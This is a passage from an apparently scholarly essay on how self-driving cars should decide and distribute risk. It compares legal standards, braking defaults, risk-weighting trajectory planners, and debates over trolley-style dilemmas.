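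The German requirements also seem to give a different answer in the lorry case. If swerving will damage only the car's paintwork and staying in lane may kill the cyclist, a system that puts human life first should swerve. The two approaches agree only partly about the motorcyclist, because the German statute has no explicit counterpart to Principle 0. A developer who takes the car's values from the law must therefore still decide which country's law to use and how to interpret it.

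### The careful and competent driver

British law takes a human driver as its standard for self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act, which CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* dates to 20 May 2024, requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. These must aim to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that they make roads in Great Britain safer. The law already uses this benchmark to decide whether a human driver is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

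The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026 in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September. The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. Ministers would use the draft's ten principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Under them, a self-driving car should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early, behave predictably and be considerate around people such as cyclists, children and disabled people. It should also avoid disproportionately raising the risk to any group of road users.

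The standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But when the government asked the public and industry in 2025 who counts as careful, no clear definition emerged. Respondents listed behaviours such as smooth braking and anticipating hazards. People in six public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and one suggested using the advanced driving test as a benchmark.

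The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a much more specific definition of a careful and competent driver for lane-keeping systems, namely someone skilled enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner. The British draft instead says that any human data used for comparison should represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Many ordinary motorists meet that description at times but would not be admitted to examiner training, so a car could pass under the British standard and fail under the Dutch one.

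Britain considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but the draft does not include one. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and collision figures are available only once the car is on the road.

The difficulty extends beyond British law. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, observe that researchers have tried to define good driving for more than a century, but no framework brings their many principles and models together. Courts have managed without one because they usually only have to decide whether somebody drove badly enough to be at fault. On a wet street lined with parked cars, one careful driver may slow to 18 mph and another to 25, and a court may find neither at fault, but a self-driving car's planner has to choose a specific speed.

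### The United Nations regulation

The international standard uses almost the same words. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation requiring automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

The regulation was not yet in force in the autumn of 2026. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the 30 July formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation counts as adopted when that period ends in late January 2027.

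The regulation leaves much of the interpretation to manufacturers. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, monitoring once the cars are in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A separate document is meant to explain how to interpret the regulation. Officials were still reviewing a revised version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

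This flexibility has an advantage over a fixed test. Developers would know exactly what to prepare for, and a car could pass the test and still drive badly elsewhere. A safety case requires the manufacturer to justify its choices for the places where the car will operate. But the approving authority needs enough expertise to challenge the argument, and two authorities may accept different arguments for the same car.

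### When a car may break a rule

Principle 1 gives a clear answer when a collision is imminent. The harder cases are those where a good driver would break a rule even though nobody is about to crash.

Crossing a solid line to pass a double-parked van is one of the easier cases. Where the traffic code lets drivers cross to avoid an "obstruction", D'Amato and colleagues would let the car treat the van as one and pass when it is reasonably safe. However, "obstruction" has the open texture that Hart described. An empty van with its hazard lights on is clearly an obstruction, but a van whose driver is waiting for a gap in the traffic is not, and the two can look alike from behind for several seconds.

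The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raised three further cases when it began work on self-driving cars: mounting the kerb, exceeding the speed limit and edging through pedestrians (MTLR, *My Car Broke the Law*, 2018).

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a self-driving car in a narrow street, and the car can let it through only by putting two wheels on an empty pavement. Most drivers would do this. No collision is imminent, so Principle 1 does not apply. If the code plainly forbids driving on the pavement, Principle 2A requires the car to stay where it is. The necessity defence might excuse a human driver because the patient could die, but the car has no information about whether there is a patient or how ill he is. The rules need an exception for emergency vehicles, which the four principles lack.

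Speeding also raises the question of whether the social contract consists of the written rules or of what people actually do. British police generally tolerate speeds up to 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. According to MTLR, the Law Commission's paper suggested giving self-driving cars a similar margin, which would make them more predictable to the drivers around them. D'Amato and colleagues reject this, finding no legal justification for breaking an absolute speed limit merely because human drivers routinely do.

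D'Amato and colleagues have a good reason for wanting self-driving cars to follow the traffic code exactly. If they do, a legislature that lowers a speed limit knows that every self-driving car will slow down. If the cars copied human habits instead, the legislature would have less control, and police leniency towards human drivers would become permission for machines to break the rules. Where a rule seems pointless, D'Amato and colleagues want the developer to raise it with regulators and obey it in the meantime.

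If people keep stepping off the kerb outside a station, a car that obeys the law exactly and always waits may never leave, while one that creeps forward uses the threat of a collision to make them give way. A human driver would make eye contact and inch ahead. The Uniform Vehicle Code requires "due care" towards pedestrians whatever the other rules permit, but that standard does not specify a distance or speed that the car's planner could use when inching forward.

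In practice, the manufacturer makes the first decision in all these cases when it writes or trains the software. A regulator may review that decision before the car is on the road, and a court may review it after a crash. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, wants the decisions disclosed sooner. Manufacturers would have to identify situations in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions and demonstrate what the car does in each. They would also have to define who can override the car and which actions a remote helper may authorise. In July 2026, the American road safety regulator warned that driverless cars were interfering with emergency crews. It is now preparing its first federal performance standards for self-driving cars, and Tsipursky argues that the standards should include such tests.

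### Braking as the default

Hölzer argues that a self-driving car about to crash should brake by default and not swerve, which would settle many of the emergency cases more simply.

He starts from United Nations Regulation 157, which covers level 3 lane-keeping systems. It permits a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and everyone else, would not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and would not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

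Hölzer finds much the same demand in the German statute. A system that must reduce harm can swerve only if it can predict with enough confidence that swerving will reduce harm. He thinks current cars can rarely predict this. Other drivers may react unpredictably, and the sensors may have missed someone. If the car leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Braking adds much less uncertainty. He also thinks that in most real dilemmas somebody will have broken the law, and he finds it questionable to endanger law-abiding people to save whoever caused the danger.

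This last argument is weaker than the one about uncertainty. A cyclist blown over by a gust has broken no law, and if a small child breaks one, it should not count against her.

The main drawback of the default is that it rules out some swerves that would have avoided a collision. It rules out more of them at higher speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed. The table uses the same response time, braking and sideways acceleration as the cyclist example.

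| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move two metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 9 m | 12 m |
| 72 km/h | 31 m | 24 m |
| 108 km/h | 65 m | 36 m |

At 36 km/h, the car can stop in less distance than it needs to swerve clear, so on a slow city street the default of braking loses nothing in a case like this. At 108 km/h, an obstacle can be too close for braking but not for swerving over a range of almost 30 metres. The calculation overstates the benefit of swerving, since it ignores the need to straighten up again and the danger of losing control, which also grows with speed.

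A car that never swerved could also fall short of what the law requires. California courts have held since 1959 that ordinary care includes swerving, as well as braking, when that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. Hard braking can also endanger others. Florida presumes that the rear driver is at fault in a rear-end crash, but an unexpected stop by the car in front can rebut that presumption.

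Hölzer proposes a default, though, that applies only until cars can manage the uncertainties better. In the first row of the cyclist example, where the car has a clear view of an empty lane, it could still swerve under Regulation 157 if it met the three conditions. His position then differs from that of D'Amato and colleagues mainly in how sure the car must be that the other lane is empty. That threshold determines whether the car hits the cyclist, but neither the regulation nor the four principles give a figure for it.

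### What companies say they do

A design that relies on the law also suits manufacturers, who want to avoid being sued. Martins Martinho's doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2022), compared scientific articles on the ethics of self-driving cars with reports by the companies that develop them. The trolley problem dominated the articles. The company reports did not address such dilemmas directly, although they alluded to extreme situations where a crash is unavoidable.

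Martins Martinho concluded that the companies seemed to have adopted a "lowest liability risk" design strategy. They relied on rules and regulations, quick investigation of incidents and algorithms for avoiding collisions. They differed over how much authority to give remote operators, one of the powers that Tsipursky wants regulators to define.

The reports show how companies present themselves, but they cannot show how the software weighs one path against another. A company's lawyers have good reason to keep any sentence about choosing between victims out of a public document. The finding is still plausible, because a company whose car obeyed the law and braked hard can defend itself more easily than one whose car swerved and killed a bystander.

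Minimising liability is a good proxy for minimising harm only to the extent that the law makes companies pay for the harm they cause. In the case of the scraped lorry, the company may owe nothing if its car hits a cyclist who fell into the lane, but may owe the lorry's owner for the paintwork if the car scrapes the lorry instead. A planner built to reduce liability would then hit the cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues reach the same result by appealing to the lorry driver's rights, but the company would reach it by considering its legal costs, so its car would behave differently if those costs changed.

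### A minimum written for people

One objection to this approach is that the law sets only a minimum, and parents teach their children to do more than avoid liability when they drive. A driver can obey every rule and still endanger or obstruct others, for example by never letting anyone merge or by passing each cyclist at exactly the legal distance.

D'Amato and colleagues can answer part of this. Their contract includes the duty of care, which requires more than the traffic code does, and Principle 2B lets a car help other road users get where they are going when the rules allow it. They also say their approach fits a form of virtue ethics that puts care for others above the letter of the law. The British draft goes further and would make being "considerate" to vulnerable road users part of the test for authorisation. But the law becomes vaguer as it covers more of what makes driving good,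 which weakens the claim that it has already settled the car's values.

A second objection is that lawmakers wrote these rules for people. Terms such as "reasonable" and "prudent" work because drivers have common sense and because a jury can ask afterwards what a reasonable person would have done. The necessity defence depends on what the defendant believed at the time, but a car has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, and its developers made the relevant choices months before the emergency.

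The reply is that courts can judge the developers instead. D'Amato and colleagues would hold programming decisions to the same standard of reasonableness as human actions, and a jury could ask whether a reasonable developer would have let the car cross the line with that view of the road. This seems workable. The developers had time to think, test and take advice, so a court could fairly expect more of them than of a startled driver.

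It will be slow, however. D'Amato and colleagues concede that very few traffic violations reach an appeal court, and that each ruling binds only the state where it was made. *Leming v. Texas* helps a developer decide how a car in Texas should handle branches and stray cyclists, but the developer must still guess how it should handle a mattress on a road in Ohio. Meanwhile, the whole fleet applies that guess on every road it uses.

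The law also gives little guidance for most of a drive, in which nobody breaks a rule and nobody crashes. A car two metres wide in a lane of three and a half can lawfully shift its position by up to a metre and a half. Keeping left brings it closer to the oncoming lorries, which mostly endanger its passengers, while keeping right brings it closer to the cyclists. As long as it stays outside both envelopes, it breaches no duty to anyone, and the four principles do not determine which side it should favour. The British draft does address this choice with its principle against raising the risk to any group disproportionately, but somebody would first have to decide what share of the risk is proportionate.

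## The view that cars should distribute risk fairly

On almost every trip, a self-driving car has to drive closer to lorries or closer to cyclists. This usually hurts no one, but the car's position in the lane changes each person's chance of injury, as do its speed past a school and the gap it leaves when it overtakes. Researchers who apply the ethics of risk to driving think the way a car distributes these small risks matters more than whom it would harm in a crash dilemma.

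*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) also uses the example of a car between a lorry and a cyclist. Moving a little to either side shifts risk between the car's passengers and the cyclist. Unlike the driver in the trolley problem, the car has more than two options, since it can take any position in its lane.

Goodall pointed out that manufacturers have a motive to favour their own passengers. Acting on it would shift the risk towards the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues mention a 2014 Google patent on positioning a car in its lane to minimise its own exposure to risk. They also cite survey respondents who thought cars that minimise overall harm were the most moral, but preferred to ride in one that would protect them no matter what. Crash totals might not show such a shift because, as Hölzer points out, a car could have fewer crashes overall and still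 move risk from its passengers to pedestrians and cyclists.

The European Union has acted against this kind of shift in risk before, when it banned bull bars on cars because they raised the risk to people outside. A planner's bias toward its own passengers is harder for an inspector to spot than a bull bar, because the bias is spread over thousands of small steering decisions.

### What European guidance asks for

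Geisslinger and colleagues reconcile the German Ethics Commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another with its willingness to let cars reduce the number of victims. The commission allowed this reduction when it is based on a forecast of probabilities, made before anyone knows who the victims would be. A planner makes this kind of forecast when it compares lane positions.

In 2020, an expert group of the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of self-driving cars. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) reports that the group treated crash dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and called for "shared ethical principles" for how cars manage risk. The group held that no single principle was enough to distribute risk ethically. It also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected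 to a similar level as other road users, and favoured a culture of responsibility on the road.

"A similar level of protection" can mean, among other things, the same treatment or a similar level of risk. A car that leaves the same gap beside a cyclist as beside a van treats them alike, but the cyclist is at much greater risk because they have no metal shell. To bring the two risks closer together, the car has to give the cyclist more room or pass more slowly. Geisslinger and colleagues interpret protection in terms of risk and built a planner that follows this interpretation.

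### Probability times harm

The planner multiplies probability by harm, much as Goodall's formula does, but keeps a separate risk R for each person nearby:

R(u) = p(u) · H(u)

Here u is a path, p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability changes along the path, and the planner uses the highest risk reached at any moment.

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. For each road user, the network gives a most likely position and a spread around it, and the planner calculates how much of that spread overlaps with the car's path. The 2022 planner leaves out the uncertainty that real cars also face from noisy sensors, misclassified objects and people hidden behind parked vehicles.

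To estimate harm, the researchers fitted a statistical model to American crash records. It calculates the chance of a serious injury or worse from the point and angle of impact, the masses and the speeds. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne lorry collide head-on at a combined speed of 22 metres per second, the car's speed changes by 20 metres per second and the lorry's by 2.

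The model excludes age and gender by design, in line with the legal ban on weighting people by personal features. It also does not rank death against a lifelong disability, a comparison that Goodall's severity formula requires. But an injury the victim recovers from can then count as much as a death, so leaving out the ranking is also a value judgment.

### Five principles in one planner

At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and discards those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would be too dangerous, for example, the car stays behind. The maximum can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner chooses among them by risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time.

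The other four principles determine how the planner scores the risk of the remaining paths:

| Principle | Symbol | What the planner measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | J_B | The average risk to everyone nearby |
| Equality | J_E | The average difference in risk between two people |
| Protection of the worst-off | J_M | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | J_R | The part of the risk for which road users are themselves responsible |

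A weighted sum combines them:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

The weights w determine how much each principle counts. The planner then adds costs for comfort and travel time.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine the principles because each one can give terrible answers alone. A car that only minimized total risk could put a great deal of risk on one person to help everyone else slightly. A car that only equalized risk would choose a path on which two people certainly die over one on which the first is safe and the second has a 1% chance of a scratch, because the two people's risks are equal on the first path. A car that only protected the worst-off would accept near-fatal injuries for a whole crowd to spare one person a 1% chance of death.

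In the trolley problem, the combined formula directs the trolley towards the one person. The two tracks score the same on equality and on protection of the worst-off, so any weight on total risk decides the outcome. If the five would each suffer a harm of only 0.2, the total is the same on both tracks, and under the other two principles the trolley goes towards the five.

The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk faced by people who helped to create the danger. It applies to a pedestrian who runs out against a red light, and also to people in motor vehicles, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road. The planner never ignores anyone's risk completely. But applying the principle requires facts that a car lacks. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life, and a camera may show the same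 thing in both cases.

### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry drives in the next lane. On path A, it stays well clear of the lorry and passes close to the cyclist. On path B, it moves towards the lorry and speeds up to get past sooner. The figures are invented and far higher than a real car would accept.

| Path | Person | Chance of a collision | Harm | Risk |
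|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cyclist | 4% | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| A | Passenger | 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| B | Cyclist | 2% | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| B | Passenger | 4% | 0.3 | 0.012 |

Path A has the lowest total risk, 0.021 against 0.024. Equality favours path B, where the two people run the same risk. Protection of the worst-off also favours B if the worst-off person is the one at highest risk, since the highest risk is 0.012 on B and 0.020 on A. But the planner's own version of this principle is based only on the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability. That harm is 0.6 on path B, where the car would hit the cyclist at a higher speed, so this version favours A.

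When the principles conflict, their weights determine which option the planner chooses, and a small weight can change the choice. If the planner considers only total risk and equality, it switches from A to B once equality has about 8% of the weight of total risk.

Equal weights are not neutral either. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles the same weight in their tests. In this example, equal weights would make the choice depend almost entirely on the worst-off term, because it is a harm of 0.5 or 0.6 while the other terms are risks of about 0.01. The researchers shrink this term by raising it to a power. The car takes path A with a power of 1 and path B with a power of 10, so the exponent determines who runs the greater risk here.

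Responsibility can change the result too. If the planner discounts the passenger's risk by 30% because he is travelling in a motor vehicle, the totals become 0.0207 for A and 0.0204 for B, so even minimising total risk now favours B. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.015 per person would rule out path A before the planner compared the two paths.

### Tests in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios set in cities, in the countryside and on motorways. Some scenarios were recorded on real roads, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. The researchers left out the responsibility principle because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

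Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner put about as much risk on the car as the selfish one, but much less on other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists gained more than the car's passengers lost, but they still faced the higher risk.

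This result is limited because the researchers measured success with the same risk estimates that the planner was designed to reduce. The simulated crashes are a more independent check. They mostly supported the result, but pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but an inaccurate risk model would be a serious problem for a planner that relies on it for every decision.

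Some of the inaccuracy will be hard to remove. The car usually cannot tell how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit or whether they are wearing seat belts. It also misses part of other people's risk, because it can estimate the chance that it will hit the cyclist but not the chance that the lorry will. The risk to its own passengers therefore looks larger by comparison, which could lead a planner with an equality term to protect them too much.

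Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the Munich planner for judging every risk from the car's own point of view. For example, a self-driving car might overtake a slower car through the other driver's blind spot and cut in front. The self-driving car has tracked the other car throughout and calculates that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver has not seen it coming and may do something unexpected.

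Their planner therefore also estimates how well other people can predict what the car will do. In one simulation, the car had to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap behind the second.

They tested three versions in 683 scenarios. The egoistic version minimised the risk to the car, the altruistic version minimised the risk to everyone else, and the collective version minimised both together. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

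The altruistic version did worst overall. It put the car at much more risk than the collective version did, without consistently making other people much safer. At junctions, when others could not predict the car well, it also covered about 11% less distance than the egoistic version and came closer to other vehicles on average.

Like the earlier tests, these are limited because the other vehicles did not react. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels, because models of how people predict a self-driving car's behavior are still at an early stage. On a real road, the car would have to estimate whether a particular driver had noticed it. If the estimate was wrong, the car could push into a narrow gap in front of a driver who hadn't seen it.

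### Claims of different strength

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) begin with what people can claim from the car. They deny that a machine can deliberate about ethics, because it doesn't understand what its numbers mean, but they hold that its behaviour can still wrong people. They imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve and gives coffee to young men but never to old women. Its designers should have constrained what it does, even though the machine has no views about women.

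Their ethical valence theory applies this to driving. Everyone on the road has a claim to safety, and the claims differ in strength, or valence. Before the car goes on the road, experts decide which facts about a person affect their claim, such as being a child or a passenger in the car. When the car cannot satisfy every claim, it follows a rule for mitigating the conflict. One rule might put the most vulnerable person first in any unavoidable collision. Another might put a child on foot ahead of the passengers, though German law would probably forbid that because age is a personal feature.

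Under the first rule, the car in the example takes path B because it is safer for the cyclist. It would do so even if path B put a risk of 0.1 on the passenger, whereas both lowest total risk and equality would then favour path A. Evans and colleagues do not say which rule is right. They want a method that can accommodate different moral positions and help find out which ones the public accepts.

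The two approaches disagree about ordinary driving. Evans and colleagues think a car in normal conditions can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, if necessary by slowing down or leaving cyclists more room. In their view, conflicts arise only in abnormal situations, such as a risky manoeuvre or an inevitable collision. Geisslinger and colleagues think the car between the lorry and the cyclist already faces a conflict, because every position it could take puts somebody at some risk.

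How often claims to safety conflict depends on what they include. If the cyclist can demand only that his risk stay below some reasonable level, Evans and colleagues are right that most drives involve no conflict, but someone must set that level, just as someone must set a maximum acceptable risk. If he can demand as little risk as possible, his claim conflicts with the passenger's whenever the car passes him.

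*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) considers what a wider range of people expect from a car's path: drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, policymakers and society as a whole. These groups may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently, so the framework still has to deal with conflicts between them.

### Who sets the weights

One objection is that choosing the weights requires the same value judgments the planner was supposed to handle. Geisslinger and colleagues do not deny this. They leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open, and want a social consensus among all road users to settle them.

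Gogoll and Müller argue for one mandatory setting for how cars distribute risk, which they think would serve everyone's interests best. Contissa and colleagues propose an "ethical knob" that lets passengers choose a setting between altruist and egoist, with higher insurance premiums for more egoist settings. The premium might pay for injuries afterwards, but a cyclist beside the car has not agreed to take on more risk in exchange for compensation. That seems a good reason to prefer a common setting, or at least to limit the settings passengers can choose.

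Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, took the weights from a survey he called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. The survey expresses each question as an inequality between weights, so the answers narrow down which weights fit people's preferences. In the example above, someone who compares only total risk and equality and picks path B must give equality at least 8% of the weight of total risk. These answers are more useful to a planner than the Moral Machine's percentages, but both surveys leave open whether a survey of what people want can justify a policy.

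People may also be less selfish about risk than the earlier surveys suggested. Krügel, a researcher at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, reports that participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. If buyers feel the same way when choosing a car, manufacturers have less reason to favour passengers.

Critics have also objected to how the formula combines its principles. Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) responded to the planner soon after it appeared in a journal. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the objection in this debate is that some principles have been taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. The cyclist example confirms that they can. Geisslinger and colleagues could reply that this is why they need weights, and that doctors who allocate scarce organs also have to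 combine conflicting principles. That explains why a compromise is necessary, but not why adding the principles up is the right way to reach one.

The best defence of this compromise is that other people can inspect it, as they can a rulebook. After a crash, an investigator could find out which principle had the most influence on the decision. The code is public, and the instructions for TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* explain how to run all 2,000 scenarios with the ethical, selfish or standard settings, which takes about two days on a suitable computer. A regulator could change a weight and see who gains and who loses.

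### When equal risk costs lives

A fair distribution of risk can also mean more deaths. Suppose the risks in the cyclist example are expected deaths per million trips. Over a billion trips, path A would be expected to kill 20 cyclists and one passenger, and path B 12 of each. Path B splits the risk equally between cyclists and passengers, but its expected total is 24 deaths rather than 21.

One reply is that the number of deaths is not all that matters. The passenger chose to travel by car and benefits from the trip, while the cyclist gets nothing from it, so it is hard to justify putting almost all the danger on the cyclist. A defender of path B could add that the eight cyclists it saves have a complaint against path A that the additional passengers do not have against path B. But this argument concerns who is responsible for the danger, so it does not support equalizing risk between two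 cyclists, or between two drivers who impose the same risk on each other. In those cases, a rule that accepts extra deaths to make the risks more equal is much harder to defend.

Geisslinger and colleagues can also point out that equality is only one term in their formula. At the 8% weight where the car switches to path B, it accepts roughly one extra death for every six deaths it removes from the gap between the two groups. A regulator who thinks that is too many extra deaths can lower the weight.

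The simulations do not show how often a real car would have to increase total risk to distribute it more equally, because both studies compared their fairer planners with selfish ones, which also leave total risk higher than it needs to be. The collective planner of Tolksdorf and colleagues minimises the sum of the car's risk and everyone else's, with no equality term, and that was enough to shift risk from other people to the car. So a good part of what cyclists and pedestrians could want from a fair planner may come from counting their risk at all, without any extra deaths for the sake of equality.

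## The view that some misalignment must be accepted and managed

Every approach so far requires someone to make a value judgment, whether about a braking figure, the meaning of "considerate" or the weight of equality against total risk. Some researchers conclude that designers should stop looking for a complete moral answer. They expect some residual misalignment, the value gap that remains after designers have applied every alignment and safety measure. In their view, people must then decide how much of it to tolerate and who should handle the conflicts that the software cannot settle.

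### What crash dilemmas can show

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to the popular practice of looking for moral answers by testing software on crash dilemmas. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset with a method for scoring software on it. Image software, for example, can be scored by the percentage of photographs it labels correctly, and this score is meaningful because each photograph has a correct label. If researchers use people's answers to the Moral Machine as the dataset, software scores well when it chooses as most respondents did. LaCroix argues that this measures agreement with average opinion, although researchers often present it as a measure of how ethical the software is.

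He calls this a category mistake, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution. They compare Foot's tram with a case that has the same number of deaths but provokes a different reaction, such as pushing a man onto the track to stop the tram, and look for what explains the different reactions. The result is a conditional claim that if people have these intuitions, a certain principle explains them, which cannot be used to certify that software is correct when it steers towards the one man.

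Someone who doubts that moral facts exist may argue that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix grants this, but wants researchers who use that standard to state that they are measuring social acceptance. Otherwise a manufacturer could call a car ethical because it did well on a set of dilemmas. He also allows that dilemmas could be used to validate software if people had already established which moral theory was correct. By the same reasoning, a German inspector could use them to check that a car ignores age, because the law already requires this.

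Engineers tend to dismiss the dilemmas for a different reason. David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, says these dilemmas interest journalists and philosophers but not engineers, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He thinks a self-driving car should never face one, because engineers design it to avoid such situations and never to react too late.

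This is the right aim, since slowing down before a blind bend prevents more harm than any rule about whom to hit. But "never" is too strong, because the car in the earlier example reacted almost at once and still could not stop in time for the cyclist who wobbled into its lane.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that a dilemma occurs and still finds no need to rank the victims. She argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because the car has limited information and because any grip a tyre uses for turning is not available for stopping. Hölzer's default of braking is a more cautious version of the same rule.

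Keeling (2019) defends the dilemmas in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejecting four arguments for ignoring them, including one he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument", which resembles Twohig's. The defence is that dilemmas isolate moral principles that designers need anyway, so it matters little how often the dilemmas occur. A car that chooses its position between a lorry and a cyclist is already trading one person's risk against another's. A dilemma with two certain outcomes removes the probabilities, which makes it easier to see whether, for example, the person who created the danger should bear more of it.

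In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) assumes that one should divert the trolley from five people to one, but still concludes that a car should not swerve to avoid somebody unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He defends this conclusion by considering who is morally and legally responsible for what. The conclusion is close to Principle 0 of D'Amato and colleagues, and an engineer can apply it to any lane change.

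LaCroix could accept most of this, because he objects to using dilemmas to test software but allows other uses. The remaining disagreement is about how much attention dilemmas deserve. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) reports that philosophers are still divided over whether the comparison with trolleys helps. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich warns that, given technical limits, trolley cases rest on assumptions that are in tension. For instance, a car that could identify everyone ahead and steer precisely between them would often have been able to stop. Himmelreich turns instead to mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view of the pavement.

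### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, studied ordinary conflicts like these. They asked 18 specialists in self-driving cars, 12 from universities and six from industry, what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, obedience to the law, fairness, comfort, efficiency, emissions, courtesy and local custom. Some concerned the human driver, such as the need for a clear warning before the car hands back control.

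The experts then watched a video. In it, a passenger will reach an important meeting on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps up its speed. A cyclist ahead is travelling half as fast. A double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty at that moment.

Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. However, only one expert, the only one with a legal background, said that it should stay there. Several said it should cross the line, arguing that a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it, that passengers lose patience, and that a car following closely may be stressful for the cyclist. Experts cited safety both as a reason to stay, to avoid a risky manoeuvre, and as a reason to cross, to end a situation that was becoming risky.

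Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from these answers. The car must always put safety first. It should act pragmatically when strict obedience to the law conflicts with values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it needs careful limits.

Suppose the car travels at 40 km/h and the cyclist at 20 km/h, and that the car starts passing 10 metres behind the cyclist and finishes 15 metres in front. Passing takes 4.5 seconds, in which the car covers 50 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed covers another 50, so the manoeuvre needs at least 100 metres of clear road. If the car can see only 80 metres ahead, it should stay behind the cyclist even if the lane looks empty. If it can see 200 metres, the guidelines would probably let it cross. Staying behind the cyclist for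 two kilometres would delay the passenger by three minutes.

The four principles of D'Amato and colleagues would keep the car behind the cyclist in both cases, because no collision is imminent and the rule is explicit. This approach has some merit, since a road authority may have painted the double line because of a dip or a hidden driveway that the car's sensors cannot detect. If so, the line was meant to replace judgments about whether it is safe to cross, and a car that crosses whenever the lane looks empty still relies on such a judgment.

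"Fully maintained" also has open texture, because every overtaking manoeuvre adds some risk. The guidelines therefore need a maximum acceptable risk, such as the one in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

The interviews are at best suggestive evidence of what experts want. Suryana and colleagues found their first participants through their professional networks, and all but one of the 18 worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Their questions about the video mainly concerned what would happen, so the opinions about what should happen came from participants who volunteered them.

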